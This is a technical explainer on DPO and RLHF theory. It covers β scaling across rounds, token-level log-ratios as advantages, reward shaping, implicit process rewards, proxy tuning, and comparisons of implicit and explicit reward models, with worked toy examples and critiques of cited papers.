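If fine-tuning is repeated for K rounds with the same β, and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the final optimum is the same as that of a single round with coefficient β/K. If β varies between rounds, the values of 1/β add up. For example, a round with β = 2 followed by one with β = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, the same as one round with β = 0.4. This assumes that each round reaches its optimum and that the reward stays fixed. If people label fresh responses in every round, the new comparisons may imply a somewhat different reward.

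TR-DPO, from Gorbatovski and colleagues, can also move the reference gradually, replacing it at intervals with a mixture of its weights and the current policy's. If mixing the weights also mixed the log-probabilities, and the policy reached its optimum for each new reference before the next update, K updates that each moved the reference a fraction α of the way would shift it as much as K · α full rounds. Mixing weights only approximates this, so the effective β is hard to state exactly. Roitman recommends the method when the loss stops improving early because the penalty has grown too large. The derivation suggests that a smaller β would help in the same way, although smaller steps may be easier to train.

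### Changing β after training

The same algebra allows developers to change β without further training. Raising the optimal policy to a power λ and the reference model to the power 1 − λ, then multiplying them, gives

π_ref^(1−λ) · π*^λ ∝ π_ref · exp(λ · r/β)

which is the optimum for a coefficient of β/λ. In the toy case, λ = 1/2 takes the β = 1 policy of (0.29, 0.29, 0.42) back to (0.52, 0.31, 0.17), exactly the optimum at β = 2. Setting λ = 2 gives the optimum at β = 0.5.

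Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. At each token, their method combines the scores of the reference model and the tuned model and samples from the result. Developers can then try many strengths of regularisation with one trained model, but they have to run both models. The result is approximate because the method normalises after every token, not over whole responses as the formula does. A λ above 1 also amplifies any error in the tuned model's log-ratios.

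Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the policy's probabilities, which doubles the weight on both the reference model and the reward, whereas halving β doubles only the weight on the reward. In the toy case at β = 1, the lower temperature raises the probability of C from 0.42 to 0.51, while halving β raises it to 0.89.

### Coefficients that vary with the data

A single β treats every pair alike, which may be too strict for some pairs and too loose for others. According to Xiao, Wang and colleagues, β-DPO recalculates the coefficient for each batch of pairs as

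β_i = [1 + α · (M_i − M₀)] · β₀

where M_i is the current implicit reward margin, M₀ is a baseline margin, β₀ is the starting coefficient and α sets how strongly β responds. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose margin is 1 above the baseline gets β = 0.15. The method also filters out outlying pairs, to avoid fitting noisy labels. Another method, ε-DPO, sets a coefficient for each pair by checking how the log-likelihood ratio responds to slightly larger and smaller values of β.

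Khorasani and colleagues instead estimate the noise scale q for each prompt and use information about how strongly people preferred a response. Annotators in their datasets grade the strength of a preference, and the method converts the grade k into a required margin τ · m(k), where τ is a constant and m(k) is larger for stronger preferences. They test two ways of combining these quantities inside the logistic function:

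- advantage only: β · h/q − τ · m(k)
- whole residual: (β · h − τ · m(k))/q

Under the advantage-only version, a prompt with q = 2 needs twice the reward gap of a prompt with q = 1 to clear its margin. Under the whole-residual version, the required gap is the same for every prompt, and a larger q only makes the loss less sensitive near that gap. Without a margin, both versions are equivalent to replacing β with β/q for that prompt. A noisier prompt then gets a smaller coefficient, which undoes the shrinkage that noise causes in ordinary DPO.

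Estimating q is difficult when most prompts have only one comparison. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single comparison can't separate the noise scale from the reward gap. To estimate q, they split the prompts into five groups and train five preliminary policies, each on four of the groups. They use each policy's log-ratios on the group it wasn't trained on to fit a small network that predicts q from the prompt, and they restrict q to between 0.5 and 2. They acknowledge that the fitted q may reflect errors in the preliminary policies as well as disagreement among annotators.

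The best version of the method also divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it won 68% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on 400 prompts and 65% on 800, as judged by a reward model. On AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.1, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. The method changes the margin, the noise scale and the treatment of length together, so these figures don't show how much the noise scale contributed.

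Recovering rewards from log-ratios is harder when β varies. If β depends only on the prompt, multiplying the log-ratios by any fixed positive number still ranks the responses to one prompt correctly, but the units of the result differ from prompt to prompt. If β varies between pairs or batches, no single number converts the final log-ratios into rewards.

### Training with a small penalty or none

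Some reinforcement learning recipes use a substantial KL penalty and others use none. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and remarked that the penalty might be unnecessary. Roitman gives a higher range for PPO, 0.01 to 0.1. He lists a KL constraint among the components shared by training on human preferences and training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer.

For verifiable rewards, many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) with a KL coefficient of 0.04, and later used 0.001 for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) and Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) removed the KL term. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Moonshot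 AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) kept a KL penalty but measured it from the policy at the start of each iteration, which is the repeated-rounds scheme above.

A tiny coefficient makes the inversion impractical even where it is valid. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.001. The optimal policy's odds of a correct response against a wrong one would be exp(1,000) times the reference model's, a factor that no real run approaches. If a run raises those odds a thousandfold, the log-ratio gap is 6.9 nats and the implicit reward gap is 0.0069 instead of 1. The policy could now answer almost every question correctly, but its log-ratios would still be a poor guide to the size of the reward.

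When β is zero, the formula gives every response an implicit reward of zero, whatever the model learned. The derivation also no longer applies, because the objective no longer includes the reference model. Any policy that produces only top-scoring responses is then optimal, however it divides probability among them, so the optimum does not determine the log-ratios.

The trained model still depends on where it started, through its initial weights, the responses it happened to sample and when training stopped. PPO also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% on each batch of data, which limits each step from the last policy but not the total distance from the reference model.

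The log-ratio then depends on the training algorithm. If each update multiplied the probabilities by exp(s · r) for some small s, then K updates would give the posterior policy with β = 1/(K · s), and the log-ratio would be proportional to the reward up to a constant. Ordinary policy gradients also scale the change in a response's score by its current probability, because the policy learns mostly from responses it samples often. In the toy case, if the policy is a table with one adjustable score per response, the first update raises the score of B by 0.25 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.15 and that of C by 0.05 × (3 − 0.40) = 0.13. The log-ratio would then rank B above C, although C has three times the reward.

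## What does the ratio mean for single tokens, and can it be reused as a reward?

The log-ratio of a response is a sum with one term for each token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that β times each term combines the token's own reward with the change that the token makes to the prospects of the rest of the response, so it is generally not the reward for that token alone. The paper also addresses a gap between PPO, which trains a policy token by token, and the original derivation of DPO, which treats the whole response as a single choice.

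### The value of a prefix

Let s be a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far, and let s′ be the same prefix with one more token, a. Each token can earn a reward r(s, a). In ordinary RLHF only the last token earns one, because the reward model scores the finished response. The soft value function V measures how promising a prefix is:

V(s) = β log E[ exp(future reward/β) ], averaged over the ways the reference model would continue from s

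V lies between the average future reward and the highest possible one. It equals β log Z(x) before the first token and 0 after the last. Choosing the next token is then a small version of the problem that the posterior formula solves, with r(s, a) + V(s′) as the reward and V(s) as β log Z. The optimal policy is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( [r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)]/β )

and taking logarithms gives the token-level result:

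β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

In reinforcement learning this quantity is an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the value of the position before it. To see how it differs from the raw reward, suppose that in the toy case A is the one-token answer "No", while B and C both begin with "Yes" and differ in their second token. With β = 1, the values of V are 0.87 at the start and 1.73 after "Yes":

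| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Reward | V after minus V before | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (completes A) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0 | +0.86 | 0.86 |
| Second token of B | 0.83 | 0.40 | 1 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
| Second token of C | 0.17 | 0.60 | 3 | −1.73 | 1.27 |

"Yes" receives no reward but has a positive log-ratio, because it makes the best response possible. The second token of B receives a reward of 1 but has a negative log-ratio, because the policy could still have produced C at that point.

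Summing the per-token terms over a full response cancels every V except the first and last, because the value after one token is the value before the next. The sum is the total reward minus β log Z(x), the same result as for whole responses. The two tokens of C give 0.86 + 1.27 = 2.13, as before.

Averaged over responses that the reference model writes, β times the log-ratio is −β · KL(π_ref, π), which is negative whenever the two models differ (−0.47 in the toy case). A log-ratio of zero is therefore an above-average score for those responses, not a neutral one. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes the preferred responses less likely, which had puzzled developers. Developers usually build the reference model by supervised training on those same responses, so the preferred responses resemble its typical output and their average log-ratio has to fall. The log-ratio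 of the rejected responses falls further, so the margin between them still grows.

### Shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied in 1999 how to add intermediate rewards without changing the best behaviour. Their method, potential-based shaping, adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ can be any function of the current state. If Φ rises towards a goal, an agent gains reward by moving closer and loses the same amount by moving back, so it gains nothing extra by going in circles. Over a whole episode the additions cancel except for the first and last values of Φ, so if Φ is zero at the end, they change the total only by a constant that depends on the starting state.

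The token-level formula has this form, with V as the potential. β times a token's log-ratio is therefore the original reward after shaping, so preferences between whole responses can't determine the rewards of single tokens. In the toy case, rewards of 0 for "Yes", 1 for the end of B and 3 for the end of C imply the same preferences as rewards of 1, 0 and 2. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward up to shaping, provided that people compare complete responses to the same prompt.

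Of these equivalent versions, the log-ratio version is the one for which V is zero at every prefix, because the policy's next-token probabilities add up to one. A policy that looked only one token ahead, weighing that token's implicit reward against the KL penalty, would therefore already be optimal. Each token's log-ratio already includes information about later tokens. A high value means that the response's prospects improved at that token compared with what the reference model would have written, but the token may not be the word that people liked.

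### When the environment replies at random

So far the next prefix has depended only on the token that the policy chose. With tools or in a conversation, it also depends on a reply from outside the model. If the reply is random, the policy has to choose before seeing it, so the average of V over possible replies replaces V(s′):

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

The terms no longer cancel exactly. Adding them up over an episode gives

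sum of β × log-ratios = total reward − V(start) − sum of [ V(s′) − E[V(s′)] ]

Each bracket is a luck term, which measures how much better or worse the situation was after the reply than it was on average. Suppose an agent can answer directly for a reward of 1, or run a search that yields a reward of 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The reference model chooses each option half of the time, and β = 1. The search is worth 2 on average, so its implicit reward is 0.38, whether it succeeds or fails. The luck terms, +8 for success and −2 for failure, account for the whole difference between the two outcomes.

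This distorts training as well as interpretation. The optimal policy in this example searches 73% of the time. Suppose people compare search transcripts with direct-answer transcripts and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. They almost always prefer a successful search but prefer a failed one only 27% of the time, so on average they prefer searching 42% of the time. DPO fits that figure, so its policy searches less often than it answers directly, even though searching has the higher average reward. Comparing a successful search with a failed one teaches the policy nothing, because the agent's own tokens are the same in both. If developers also include the tool's output in the loss, training raises the model's probability of good search results, and the model overestimates how well its tools work.

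The proof by Rafailov and colleagues assumes that each token leads to exactly one next state and that the policy can never return to an earlier one. Both hold for a single written response. The researchers also suggest that DPO on full trajectories could teach web-browsing agents to explore optimally, and they propose extending it to conversations. Their derivation does not support either use when the website's or user's replies vary. Comparing two continuations that start after the same reply would remove the effect of chance in that reply, but not in later ones.

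### Can DPO locate an error within a response?

In the same 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues studied credit assignment, the problem of tracing an outcome back to the steps responsible for it. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, where each label covers a whole summary. In one post, the writer had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to say the offer was $250,000 for a management position, and computed β times the log-ratio of each token. The tokens for the false salary and the false position stood out, while the rest kept similar values. Two other altered summaries showed the same pattern, with "busted knee" and "iPhone" as the wrong words.

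The researchers edited these three examples themselves, and they call the result qualitative. The result shows that a model can learn something about single tokens from labels on whole responses, but not how often the largest changes fall on real errors.

In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train ten models on pairs of correct and incorrect SQL database queries, and six became less accurate. In one query that would not run, the log-ratio gave an exceptionally high reward to a wrong token that did not appear in the training data. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. The average implicit reward of the model's own queries kept rising after their accuracy began to fall.

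The problem mostly disappeared when Liu and colleagues added written reasoning steps before each query in the training data. The share of broken queries then fell from 7.6% to 5.1% during DPO, and accuracy rose from 57.4% to 61.9%. So the quality of token rewards depends on the form of the responses as well as the labels.

### Beam search as a search for reward

The token-level formula also links two ways of searching for good text. Some systems train a separate value function and use it to search for the continuation with the highest total score. Rearranging the formula and adding it up over a partial response gives

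sum of [ r + β log π_ref ] + V(last prefix) = V(start) + β × sum of log π*

Because the start is fixed, the continuation with the best total score also has the highest probability under the optimal policy. (V(start) has a minus sign in the paper, which doesn't affect the search.) So if DPO has reached the optimum, searching for probable text under the trained model should work as well as searching with a value function.

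Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of one. They used 256 held-out Reddit posts and three values of β, and GPT-4 compared each summary with the one people had preferred. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, although GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The researchers interpreted the decline as over-optimisation of the learned reward.

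The gain with five beams is probably real, since the standard error of a win rate on 256 posts is about 3 points. Its cause is less certain, because the experiment covered only DPO models and beam search may also help an ordinary language model. The growth in length is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because searching for the most probable text does not generally favor long answers.

### How token rewards change during training

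Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked the implicit reward of each token through a DPO run. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 examples with β = 0.1 and saved 15 checkpoints. For 200 test examples, they marked the 20% of tokens whose implicit reward was largest in absolute value. Only 56% of the tokens marked early in training were also marked late in training, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

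They infer that the noisy token rewards others had found, such as high values for punctuation and line breaks, appear early in training and settle later. The evidence that they settle is weak. The ranking did grow more similar to the one at the final checkpoint, but it had to, because the final checkpoint matches itself perfectly. The learning rate also shrank over the run, so any quantity would have changed less towards the end.

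The implicit reward fluctuated more between checkpoints at positions where the reference model was less sure of the next token (a rank correlation of 0.86). Se-DPO uses this relationship to weight each token's implicit reward in the DPO loss. A very small network sets the weights from the size of the implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty, and updates them throughout training. In a separate run, the most heavily weighted tokens early and late in training overlapped by only 33.6%.

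With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Se-DPO won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.8% for DPO and 41.2% for a version that fixed the weights early in training. Its answers were also longer, but it still led by about 9 points after a correction for length. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, its average fell from 8.2 to 6.9. In a similar run, its scores for reasoning, coding and mathematics were all below 5.

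Weighting tokens unequally amounts to using a different β for each one, which breaks the cancellation DPO relies on. Once two responses diverge, their tokens follow different prefixes, so the normalising terms differ and remain in the loss. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their loss as an approximation. They also acknowledge that reward shaping leaves token rewards ambiguous, and adopt the log-ratio version as a convention.

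### Step rewards without step labels

For a long mathematical solution, a reward at every step can be more useful than a single reward at the end. Training a model to give such rewards, called a process reward model, normally requires a label for each step. In Math-Shepherd, a language model completes the solution several times from each step, and the share of completions that reach the correct answer becomes that step's label. With eight completions per step, labeling a ten-step solution takes 80 extra completions.

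*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* avoids this by reusing the log-ratio. Write r̂(y) for the implicit reward of a whole response. Then, for any prefix of the response,

β × log-ratio of the prefix = β log E[ exp(r̂(y)/β) ], averaged over the reference model's completions

The reward for a step is the change in this quantity over that step. In the toy case, the prefix "Yes" has a value of 0.86, between the average implicit reward of its completions (0.46) and the highest (2.13). *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* proves that the value always lies in this range. It argues that this improves on labels from sampled completions, which are too low when the sampling model rarely solves the problem and too high when one lucky success is enough to label a step good.

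The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, because probabilities add up to one. It guarantees that the step rewards are consistent with r̂, but not that r̂ is accurate. The researchers trained r̂ on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, using only whether the final answer was correct. They set β to 0.05 and tried several losses, including DPO. To test the model, they sampled up to 64 solutions to a problem, scored each by its worst step and kept the one with the highest score. The implicit model beat their version of Math-Shepherd, whose step labels took about 39 times as much computation to produce as training on final answers. Adding those step labels to the implicit model's training did not improve it further.

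Their most effective loss was cross-entropy, which treats σ(r̂) as the probability that a solution is correct and needs no pairs. The formula limits how high the rewards can be overall, because the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference model's responses is always 1. This limit is easy to miss with the pairwise loss, which uses only differences between rewards. If half of the reference model's solutions are correct and all of those receive the same reward, then with β = 0.05 that reward is at most 0.05 × log 2 ≈ 0.035, which corresponds to a predicted 51% chance of being correct. Wrong solutions can still receive very low scores, so the model can rank solutions to a problem well, but its scores are poor estimates of the probability of being correct.

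The tuned models that were best at choosing among solutions were no better than before at producing them, and the only model that improved at producing solutions was the worst at choosing among them. A log-ratio can therefore be useful as a reward even when the tuned model is not the policy that developers want.

PRIME (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it derives token-level rewards during training from labels on final answers alone. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) reports that PRIME uses these rewards directly to estimate advantages for policy updates, whereas the earlier work used such rewards only to choose among finished solutions.

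A known risk of step rewards is that a policy can learn to produce steps that a process reward model scores spuriously high. PURE addresses this by putting most of the weight on the lowest-scoring step. With log-ratios from a fixed pair of models, shaping offers some protection because the step rewards add up to the reward for the whole response. Splitting that reward across steps creates no new way to exploit it, although any fault in the whole-response reward remains. Discounting later rewards, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do, would remove this protection because the V terms would no longer cancel.

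### Guiding a larger model with a smaller pair

Fine-tuning a small model takes little compute, and proxy tuning uses the resulting log-ratio to steer a larger model as it writes. At each token, it multiplies the larger model's probabilities by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small untuned model's, then rescales them to add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, if the small tuned model is optimal, this ratio is the exponentiated advantage, so proxy tuning resembles methods that train a separate network to guide each token.

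However, the advantage contains the small reference model's V, which depends on how that model would continue. Suppose a larger model also says "Yes" 30% of the time, but follows it with C half of the time instead of one time in six. "Yes" is then a better start for the larger model, whose own optimal policy would say "Yes" 83% of the time and produce C in 73% of responses. Proxy tuning says "Yes" 71% of the time and produces C in 62% of responses. After "Yes", its probabilities are exactly optimal, because there are no later tokens to account for. Weighting whole responses by the small pair's ratio would also give the exact optimum, since the V terms cancel, but it would require sampling many responses and choosing among them.

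*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the ratio to produce training data instead. The researchers tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with DPO, then sampled from each pair using this score for every candidate token:

score = (1 − α) · log( π_tuned / π_ref ) + α · log π_tuned = log-ratio + α · log π_ref

At α = 1 this is ordinary sampling from the tuned model. Lowering α reduces the weight of the reference model, and at α = 0 only the log-ratio remains. A filter removes tokens that the tuned model considers far less likely than its first choice, which does some of the reference model's work of keeping the text plausible. The larger model first trains on these samples by supervised learning. A round of DPO follows, in which the samples count as preferred over the larger model's own responses. The table gives the average of four win rates on AlpacaEval 2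 and a similar benchmark, Arena-Hard:

| Training data for the larger model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary samples from the tuned small model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Samples chosen with the log-ratio | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| The same samples, followed by DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Scores on seven tests of general ability changed by less than one point after the full procedure. As α fell, the implicit reward of the samples kept rising, but the score from an explicit reward model stayed roughly level once α was below 0.5. The best results came from α between 0.3 and 0.5, so scoring by the log-ratio alone was not optimal. Gains were larger when the two models were closer in size. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less from a 1.5-billion-parameter model than from one of its own size.

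The log-ratios can also be used just to select tokens for training, in which case their scale doesn't matter as long as they rank the tokens within a response roughly correctly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, used a small DPO model only to choose which tokens a larger model should train on. They kept the 30% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one. This outperformed the methods they compared it with, and it worked for larger models with up to 16.8 times as many parameters as the small one.

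Scale does matter in proxy tuning, where the ratio multiplies the larger model's probabilities directly. For the same reward, a small model tuned at β = 0.1 pushes the larger one ten times as hard, in nats, as one tuned at β = 1. The models must also share a vocabulary, or their token probabilities can't be multiplied. Training on generated text avoids the vocabulary problem and doesn't require the models to have the same V, but the larger model then learns only from text that the small one can write. In every version, the small pair's ratio has to score the relevant text correctly. That is most doubtful where a larger model is most useful, such as on a proof too hard for the small model.

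## Do trained models carry the reward the formula predicts?

Reusing a log-ratio as a reward works only if training brought the model close to the policy that the formula describes. If it didn't, there are three possible causes. The identity linking the reward to the log-ratio may not hold for that kind of policy, DPO may have estimated the wrong policy from good comparisons, or the comparisons may have been too few or too similar to determine the policy.

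### When the network cannot express the reward

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. Gopalan and colleagues built a small example in which it can't. There is one prompt with three responses, whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Call them best, middle and worst. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

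e^(−θ) for best, e^θ for middle, and 1 for worst

A positive θ favours the middle response and a negative θ favours the best one. The worst response always lies between the other two, so no value of θ ranks all three correctly.

Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are −βθ for best, βθ for middle and 0 for worst. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between middle and worst. The true reward gap between them is 1, so DPO matches the data by setting βθ = 1. The same θ also puts the best response 1 below the worst, and there are too few comparisons involving the best response to prevent it. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large β, but an exact calculation at β = 1 shows the same pattern:

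| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons middle against worst | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons best against middle | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

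In the second row, DPO favours the second-best response and gets less reward than the model it started from, even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data and a perfectly minimised loss. With an accurate reward, the best policy under RLHF gets at least as much reward as the reference model in any policy class, because the unchanged reference is always an option and has no KL penalty.

DPO lowers the expected reward in this example only when the data is lopsided. If people compare the other two pairs equally often, they must compare the middle response with the worst more than about 3.6 times as often as either of those pairs. Sampling both responses from this reference model would produce the three pairs equally often, and DPO would then improve on the reference model. Lopsided counts are more likely when the pairs come from a public dataset of responses written by other models. The example also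 shows that DPO can lower the expected reward even when the reference model gives every response a reasonable probability, a condition that some earlier work had proposed as a safeguard.

In the last row, the RLHF policy is the best one available for the true reward, but its log-ratios rank the worst response above the middle one. Inverting the identity recovers a reward only from the unrestricted optimum, which no available policy reaches here. So even if RLHF on a known reward worked perfectly, the trained language model's log-ratios could misrepresent that reward.

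### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the loss, so that δ can absorb the part of the true reward that the network can't express. Without a restriction, δ could explain all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

E[δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x)] = 0, averaged over the prompts and the reference model's responses

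where the gradient is taken with respect to the network's weights. Near the reference model, adding such a δ to the reward does not change the RLHF optimum, so δ is free to vary without affecting the answer that training should reach.

In the example, the gradient is −1 for best, +1 for middle and 0 for worst, so the condition forces best and middle to have the same δ. The gap of 1 between them must therefore come from θ, which gives θ = −0.5 at β = 1 however often people compared each pair. The δ of the worst response accounts for the remainder. RLHF gives about −1.0. The values differ because the argument treats the network as linear around the reference model, and β = 1 lets the model move too far for that approximation to hold. At β = 10 the argument gives −0.050 and RLHF gives −0.053.

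The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested whether each gave the better of two responses a higher score. The test pairs came from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark for reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the untrained model:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO |
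|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.3 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 11.3 | 22.2 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

When Llama 3.1 8B answered the MMLU-Pro questions itself, its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was smaller when the training and test questions came from the same benchmark (52.0% against 46.6%). AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when the researchers froze most of the network, as expected if limited capacity were the problem.

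The proof may not explain these gains. A full-size network has far more weights than there are training examples, so the gradients of different responses are probably linearly independent. In that case only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The large-model version enforces the condition only approximately, one batch at a time, and deliberately keeps δ away from zero. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra numbers in δ acting as regularisation.

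### Implicit and explicit reward models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, studied how well the implicit reward ranks responses that were not in the training data. They compared it with an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences from the same starting model. The starting models were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

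On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit reward models did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit models were 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate in the worst case. Lin and colleagues also tested changes in prompts and responses separately. To change the prompts, they took models trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept familiar prompts and used responses written by a different model. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

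The difference carries over to training. In iterative DPO, the current model writes new responses, a reward model ranks them, and another round of DPO trains on the result. Starting from Gemma 2B, Lin and colleagues ran two rounds with each kind of reward model and measured win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length:

| Reward model | Before training | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
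| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The explicit model improved the initial DPO result by nearly four points, and the implicit one improved it by about one. These results come from one small model on one benchmark, but iterative training is a demanding test because both the prompts and the responses drift away from the original data.

An implicit reward model can tell correct answers from wrong ones without being able to write correct ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, contrary to a common explanation that implicit models have a harder task than explicit ones because they must also learn to generate good answers. Suppose we multiply the reference probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), where δ here is the desired reward margin, and rescale so that the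 probabilities sum to 1. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward exactly δ above every wrong one, but the total probability of a correct answer has grown by at most that factor. If the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, a margin of 1 at β = 0.1 raises this only to about once in 45,000.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard. After training on correct and incorrect routes, a Pythia-1B model used as an implicit reward model identified the correct route in 99.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. The implicit reward model did not generate any correct routes when asked to produce them.

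Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how each kind of model computes its reward. An explicit reward model applies a final layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses that mean the same thing. The implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one wording may leave the probability of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. The researchers tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. Implicit reward models were less robust than explicit ones to paraphrased or translated test responses. They also tended to be somewhat worse on the original test set, where Lin and colleagues had found that the two kinds performed equally well.

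On two mathematics datasets and one code dataset, however, implicit reward models did at least as well as explicit ones. The finding from 2024 therefore holds for changes of wording but not for every change of subject. The mathematics results also agree with those in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, where implicit reward models were good at choosing among solutions.

*RMGAP* gives a more recent comparison on picking the best of several responses. The log-ratio of a Tülu 3 model built on Llama 3.1 8B was right 31.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for an explicit reward model of the same size and family. The two models were not matched for training data, which could account for much of the gap in accuracy.

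In the matched experiments, both kinds of model were trained on the same pairs with the same loss, so the weakness comes from the estimate rather than from the identity or the data. A language model's probabilities generalise judgements about meaning poorly.

### Why implicit rewards fall during training

During DPO training, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response often fall. Part of this decline is inevitable, because the average implicit reward of the reference model's responses is −β · KL(π_ref, π), which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the two models differ.

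This result covers all the reference model's responses, so it doesn't show what happens to the preferred ones. Suppose that A, B and C in the toy case each stand for many wordings. A pair can then contain two different A answers, each equally likely to be preferred. If people compare pairs sampled from the reference model, an A answer is preferred in 59% of pairs, mostly because the other answer is also an A. At the exact optimum, the average log-ratio is −0.27 for preferred responses and −0.66 for the others. Both are negative even though the policy is optimal, because probability has moved to C, which rarely appears in the data.

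*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the rule behind this. DPO raises the likelihood of a response when its true win rate is higher than the win rate the current model implies. At the start of training, the model implies a 50% win rate for every response. An A answer wins only 42% of its comparisons, so its likelihood falls, even though most of the preferred responses are A answers.

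Implicit rewards decline more when the reference model has already trained on the preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries with and without a supervised stage before DPO. With the supervised stage, the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses both declined while the margin between them grew. Without it, the implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed above zero, and the average showed little trend.

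A fall in likelihood is therefore no proof of a failure. What matters is which responses gain the probability.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss constrains only the odds between the two responses, so it does not control how much probability goes to other responses. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) conclude from this that the KL penalty in DPO's derivation has no real effect on such pairs, and they replace it with supervised training on the reference model's own data.

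Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls while the loss improves. They separate benign cases, in which the probability moves to responses that are just as good, from catastrophic ones. To rule out complications, they trained on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs:

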